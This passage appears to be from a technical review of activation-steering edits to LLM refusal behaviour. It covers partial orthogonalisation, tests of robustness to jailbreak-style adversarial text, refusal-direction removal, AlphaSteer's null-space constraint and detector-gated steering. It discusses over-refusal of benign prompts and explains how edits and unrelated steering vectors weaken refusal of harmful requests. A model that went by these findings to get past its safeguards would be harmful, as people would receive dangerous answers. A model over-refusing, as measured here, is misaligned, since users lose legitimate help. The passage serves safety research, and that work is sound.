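The adversarial text comes from a public collection of passages that people wrote to make models answer requests they would normally refuse. The robustness test measures whether the behaviour that the edit should preserve also survives on prompts unlike those used to fit the edit. It doesn't measure whether the edit still reduces over-refusal on new prompts.

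Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier methods and benchmarks. By their count, eight included some test of general abilities, two tested a related behaviour and none tested robustness.

### Partial orthogonalisation

One of the methods they tested is partial orthogonalisation, which Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*. It tries to remove over-refusal while leaving correct refusals alone, in three steps:

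1. Calculate two differences of means from 128 harmful, 128 borderline and 128 harmless prompts. Harmful minus harmless, rescaled to length 1, gives the true-refusal direction v. Borderline minus harmless gives the over-refusal vector w.
2. Subtract from w some or all of its component along v: w′ = w − λ(v·w)v.
3. Rescale w′ to length 1 and project it out of the activations at every layer and token position.

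With λ = 1, the new vector is perpendicular to v, and a lower λ leaves some overlap. Suppose v = (1, 0), w = (3, 4) and a harmful prompt has the activation (5, 1), which has a component of 5 along v.

| λ | Direction projected out | Component along v afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.80) | 2.72 |
| 0.5 | (0.35, 0.94) | 4.05 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 5 |

Full orthogonalisation makes w′ perpendicular to v, so projecting out w′ leaves the component along v unchanged for any prompt. This guarantee is stronger than one that covers only a sample of prompts, but it applies only to a single direction at the layer and token position where the researchers measured it. They also project w′ out at every other layer, where the true-refusal direction may be different and need not be perpendicular to w′.

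The table shows how much the orthogonalisation mattered in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Direction removed | Harmful prompts answered | OR-Bench-Hard prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| True refusal | 93.0% | 100% |
| Over-refusal, as first calculated | 46.1% | 100% |
| Over-refusal, orthogonalised | 3.1% | 65.6% |

The test used 128 harmful prompts, so the rise from 2.3% to 3.1% means the model answered one more of them. Without orthogonalisation, it answered 56 more. Orthogonalisation also made the edit less effective on borderline prompts, because part of what it protects contributes to over-refusal.

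The benefit was smaller on borderline prompts from other datasets. Across five models, compliance rose by 13 to 51 percentage points on OR-Bench-Hard, the source of the over-refusal vector, but changed by only −1 to +6 points on OKTest, a separate set of safe questions. Llama-3-8B had little room to improve on OKTest because it started at 96%. On 66 hard XSTest prompts, Llama-2-7B's compliance rose from 13.6% to 42.4% in one of the paper's tables and to 57.6% in another. The last two figures add up to 100%, so one of them may be a refusal rate entered as a compliance rate.

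Wang and colleagues also measured general abilities, which Goyal and Daumé overlook in their review. Accuracy on MMLU and on the science test ARC-Challenge changed by about one point at most. In a related experiment, they added the true-refusal direction as well as projecting out the over-refusal one, and Llama-2-7B's TruthfulQA score rose from 45.3 to as much as 64.6. They attribute this to more cautious answers and more refusals. Arditi and colleagues found that TruthfulQA accuracy fell after they removed a refusal direction. These results suggest that TruthfulQA partly measures the behaviour being edited, so it is a poor choice as an unrelated task.

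### What happened in 20 comparisons

Goyal and Daumé compared five methods in four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B. Four of the methods add a vector to the activations. This is either a difference of means, the weights of a linear probe, a vector trained to make the desired answers more likely, or a vector trained on a mixture of that objective and the probe's. The fifth method, partial orthogonalisation, removes a direction, so only four of the 20 comparisons are direct evidence about projection.

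All five methods had an explicit safeguard for correct refusals. Partial orthogonalisation has one built in, and for the other four, the researchers included refusals of harmful requests among the examples of desired behaviour. They fitted each edit on 256 examples. To test robustness, they combined each of 25 adversarial texts with each of 100 harmful requests, for a total of 2,500 prompts.

On ordinary harmful prompts, the share of safe answers changed by between −10 and +5 percentage points, averaging −1. With adversarial text, it fell in all 20 comparisons, by 5 to 30 points and by 16 on average. The paper reports the falls in Llama-3.1-8B as 35% to 55%, but these are relative to a starting value of 55%, so the absolute falls were 19 to 30 points.

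The results for partial orthogonalisation were as follows.

| Model | OR-Bench-Hard prompts answered | Safe answers, ordinary harmful prompts | Safe answers, with adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% → 100% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% → 87% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% → 92% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 35% → 55% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

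This edit looks almost perfectly selective on the control test but much less selective on the robustness test. It made Llama-3.1-8B answer every test prompt from OR-Bench-Hard and reduced the model's safety by only 3 points on ordinary harmful prompts. On the robustness test, safety fell by 25 points.

Part of that gap comes from where the two rates start. A fall from 97% to 94% is a fall of 0.72 in log-odds. The same fall in log-odds would lower a rate of 55% to 37%, so an edit that weakened refusal equally on both kinds of prompt could still produce about 18 of the 25 points. This calculation is rough because it treats every prompt in a group as having the same chance of a safe answer. If it is right, adversarial prompts, like borderline ones, can reveal a weakening that barely changes the rate on ordinary harmful prompts.

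Equal weakening on ordinary harmful prompts and on prompts with adversarial text can't explain all of the results. In nine comparisons, including all five in Gemma, safety rose on ordinary harmful prompts and fell with adversarial text. Llama-3.2-3B gives the fairest comparison because its two safety rates start only 3 points apart. Its safety rate fell by 8 to 15 points with adversarial text and changed by −8 to +1 points on ordinary harmful prompts.

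The tuning may also have widened the gap, because it rewarded refusal of ordinary harmful prompts but used no adversarial ones. JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful instructions, so the requests used for fitting and testing probably overlap, unless the researchers extended the set. Either problem would make the control test easier to pass.

The 2,500 adversarial prompts use only 25 adversarial texts, so they provide less information than 2,500 independent prompts would. If the effect of an edit varied between texts with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average effect would have a standard error of 4 points. A loss of 25 points would still be clear, but a loss of 9 or 10 would be less certain. The 20 comparisons share these texts and come from only four models, so they aren't independent either.

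Including refusals of harmful prompts in the examples as a safeguard made little difference to the results of the four addition methods. For the difference of means in Llama-3.1-8B, the loss with adversarial text was 28 points with or without these refusals.

### Why adversarial text exposes the loss

Goyal and Daumé propose an explanation based on where the activations lie. In a plot of the first two principal components at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, harmful requests with adversarial text were much closer to harmless prompts than ordinary harmful requests were. Under this explanation, an edit that makes the model more willing to answer prompts in that region will affect both the harmful requests with adversarial text and the harmless prompts.

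Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score is above 0. An ordinary harmful prompt scores 4, a borderline prompt 1.5, and a harmful prompt with adversarial text 1. An edit that lowers every score by 2 makes the model answer the borderline prompt and still refuse the ordinary harmful one, but it also makes the model answer the harmful prompt with adversarial text. A smaller uniform reduction wouldn't solve this, because any reduction large enough to make the model answer the borderline prompt would also make it answer the adversarial one, which starts with a lower score.

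The example applies to methods that add the same vector everywhere. Projection could in principle lower the borderline score more than the adversarial one, but the results for partial orthogonalisation suggest that this form of projection didn't do so sufficiently. The plot is only indirect evidence, because two principal components leave out most of the activation and the researchers didn't test the explanation by changing the activations.

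Fitting the edit on adversarial prompts might reduce the loss, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the improvement may not extend to new kinds of attack.

### What the general tests missed

Most edits had little effect on fluency, MMLU or GSM8K, but some of this evidence is weak. Gemma-2-2B scored 0% on GSM8K before any edit, mainly because it didn't follow the required answer format, so its score couldn't fall. Goyal and Daumé report that more lenient grading also showed no clear difference between the edited and original models.

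On MMLU, scores fell by 7 or 8 points in three comparisons, which the paper doesn't count as significant. With 500 questions, an unpaired difference of 8 points is about 2.5 standard errors. Among so many tests, a few differences this large are likely to occur by chance, but the results don't establish that the abilities were unchanged. The benchmarks also provide little evidence about long chains of thought, where reasoning models lost accuracy after removal.

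Only the vector trained directly on desired answers in Qwen2.5-7B clearly failed. It lowered MMLU accuracy by 29 points and raised perplexity from 3.8 to 16.0. It also had the smallest loss with adversarial text of all 20 comparisons, at 5 points. A damaged model may write text too incoherent to be harmful, so a high safety score means little without the general test results.

The researchers found the same pattern when they steered models to rely on a supplied passage that contradicted what the models had learned in training. In the control test, the questions came without a passage, and accuracy changed by −7 to +5 points. In the robustness test, the passage gave a related but irrelevant fact, such as the winner of a championship in a different year. Accuracy fell in all 20 comparisons, by 10 to 25 points.

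This result supports testing on changed prompts, though it is less surprising than the one for refusal. The edit is meant to make the model rely more on the passage, and the robustness test uses passages it shouldn't rely on. The loss may come more from the intended effect being too broad than from damage to a separate ability.

### When edits with other aims weaken refusal

An edit made for an unrelated purpose can still weaken refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), adding a vector for self-awareness to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 42%. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that adding vectors learned from benign data, including vectors for general compliance and for writing answers in JSON, weakened refusal in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Gemma models. The formatting vector is the better example of an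 unrelated edit, because a compliance vector could be expected to reduce refusal.

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found that adding random vectors or vectors for harmless concepts could also make models comply with harmful requests.

All three studies add vectors, which can push activations beyond the range that the model normally produces, so their results may not apply to removal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* tests removal more directly. It took a refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B, used a fitted rotation to find the matching direction in models with other architectures, and removed it there. As a control, it removed a random direction perpendicular to the model's own refusal direction. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that got unsafe answers.

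| Model | No edit | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2-7B, at its Mamba output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |

In Falcon-Mamba, the rise in judged compliance depended on removing the refusal direction, but in RWKV-6, removing a random direction produced more than half of the same rise. Refusal in RWKV-6 seems fragile enough for an unrelated deletion to disturb it, although some of the rise may come from the judge, since safety judges can disagree and can mistake broken text for compliance. A researcher who deletes a style or topic direction from such a model should therefore check whether the deletion also changed refusal.

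Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that a suppressed behaviour can return while the chosen SAE features stay close to their clamped values, so suppression can be less complete than it looks.

### Null-space constraints

Some methods try to spare benign prompts by design. *AlphaSteer* makes models refuse more adversarial requests, so it adds refusal instead of removing it, but its constraint addresses the same problem of selectivity. It changes an activation h to

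h′ = h + sDPh

where s is the strength of the edit, D is a learned matrix and P is a projection fixed in advance. P keeps only the part of h that lies in the null space of the benign activations, meaning the directions along which none of the benign activations in the fitting sample has any component. For those activations, Ph = 0 and the edit does nothing, whatever D is.

The method then chooses D by minimising

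‖DPHₘ − R‖² + α‖DP‖²

The columns of Hₘ are activations from harmful prompts, and every column of R is the same refusal vector r. The first term is small when the edit adds approximately r to each harmful activation. The second term penalises large values to limit overfitting, and α sets its weight.

For example, suppose every benign activation in the sample has a third coordinate of 0. Then P keeps only the third coordinate. If the method learns to add r to the harmful activation (2, 1, 3), it will add r multiplied by one third of the third coordinate to any activation.

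| Activation | Share of r added |
|---|---|
| Benign, in the sample: (4, 2, 0) | 0% |
| Harmful, in the sample: (2, 1, 3) | 100% |
| Benign, new: (1, 2, 0.3) | 10% |
| Harmful, new: (4, 1, 0.3) | 10% |

The constraint guarantees the first row, but the guarantee does not extend to new prompts. New benign prompts may have components that the sample lacked, and new harmful prompts may have too little of the component that triggers the edit.

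In practice, the guarantee is approximate even for the sample. When there are more benign prompts than dimensions, their activations usually have at least a small component in every direction, so there is no exact null space. *AlphaSteer* therefore treats the smallest of these components as zero. Treating more directions this way gives the edit more freedom to act on harmful prompts but also lets it disturb benign ones more.

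*AlphaSteer* uses a more flexible edit than projecting out a direction. Projection can only change the component it detects, while *AlphaSteer* can detect one component and add a vector that points in a different direction. Its results are therefore not evidence that a removal edit would spare benign prompts equally well.

The tests on safe XSTest prompts were encouraging. The table shows the share that each model answered.

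| Model | No steering | Refusal vector added to every prompt | *AlphaSteer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.4% | 4.0% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.2% | 71.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.0% | 6.0% | 79.2% |

Under *AlphaSteer*, compliance fell slightly in all three models, by 3, 4 and 7 answers out of 250 safe prompts. The constraint clearly avoided most of the damage that the unrestricted vector caused. The average rate of successful defence over seven kinds of attack rose from 21–48% to 92–98%.

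*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that its competing method had a better trade-off between the effect of steering and MMLU accuracy in three models, and that *AlphaSteer* did particularly badly in Qwen2.5-7B. Researchers may not tune a rival method as carefully as their own, so this comparison doesn't overturn the original results, but it does suggest that the constraint alone doesn't ensure good performance in a new setting.

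### Intervening only when a detector fires

Another way to spare benign prompts is to leave them out of the edit. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* uses a linear probe to score each prompt once. If the score is above a threshold, the method adds a refusal direction throughout the answer. Otherwise, the model runs unedited.

If the detector doesn't flag a prompt, the output is exactly what the original model would have produced. A null-space constraint doesn't guarantee this for new prompts. But if the detector flags a benign prompt, that prompt gets the full edit.

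With the detector, Falcon-Mamba refused 12.0% of borderline XSTest prompts, the same as without any defence. Adding the direction to every prompt raised this to 86.0%. However, the detector's training data came from the same distribution as these test prompts, so the result only shows how the method performs on prompts similar to those the detector has seen.

The detector wrongly flagged 21% of prompts on OR-Bench-Hard, which was new to it, and the steered model refused 46.3%. Replacing the steering with a fixed refusal message whenever the detector fired gave a refusal rate of 47.5%. If the 21% applies to the same prompts, the fixed message can have added at most 21 points of over-refusal, and less if the model would have refused some of the flagged prompts anyway. The similar refusal rates mean that steering was no more selective than the fixed message, and that the detector supplied the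 selectivity in both cases.

Like any probe, the detector can also learn the wrong feature. When the researchers trained it only on plain harmful and benign prompts, it flagged every benign prompt placed inside an adversarial template, in both transformers and at both tested sites in Zamba2. Adding benign prompts in such templates to the training data fixed this everywhere except at one of the Zamba2 sites. The detector made the opposite error in RWKV-6, where one published style of adversarial text reduced the share of harmful prompts the detector flagged from 100% to 0%.

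Tests on unrelated tasks can reveal false alarms that borderline prompts miss. The detector in this study never fired on MMLU or TruthfulQA, so the method couldn't change those scores. *AlphaSteer* compares its method with an earlier form of conditional steering. With the earlier method, Llama-3.1-8B still answered 90.0% of safe XSTest prompts, but it and the other two models scored 0% on both mathematics benchmarks. The researchers think the trigger misclassified mathematics problems as harmful requests.
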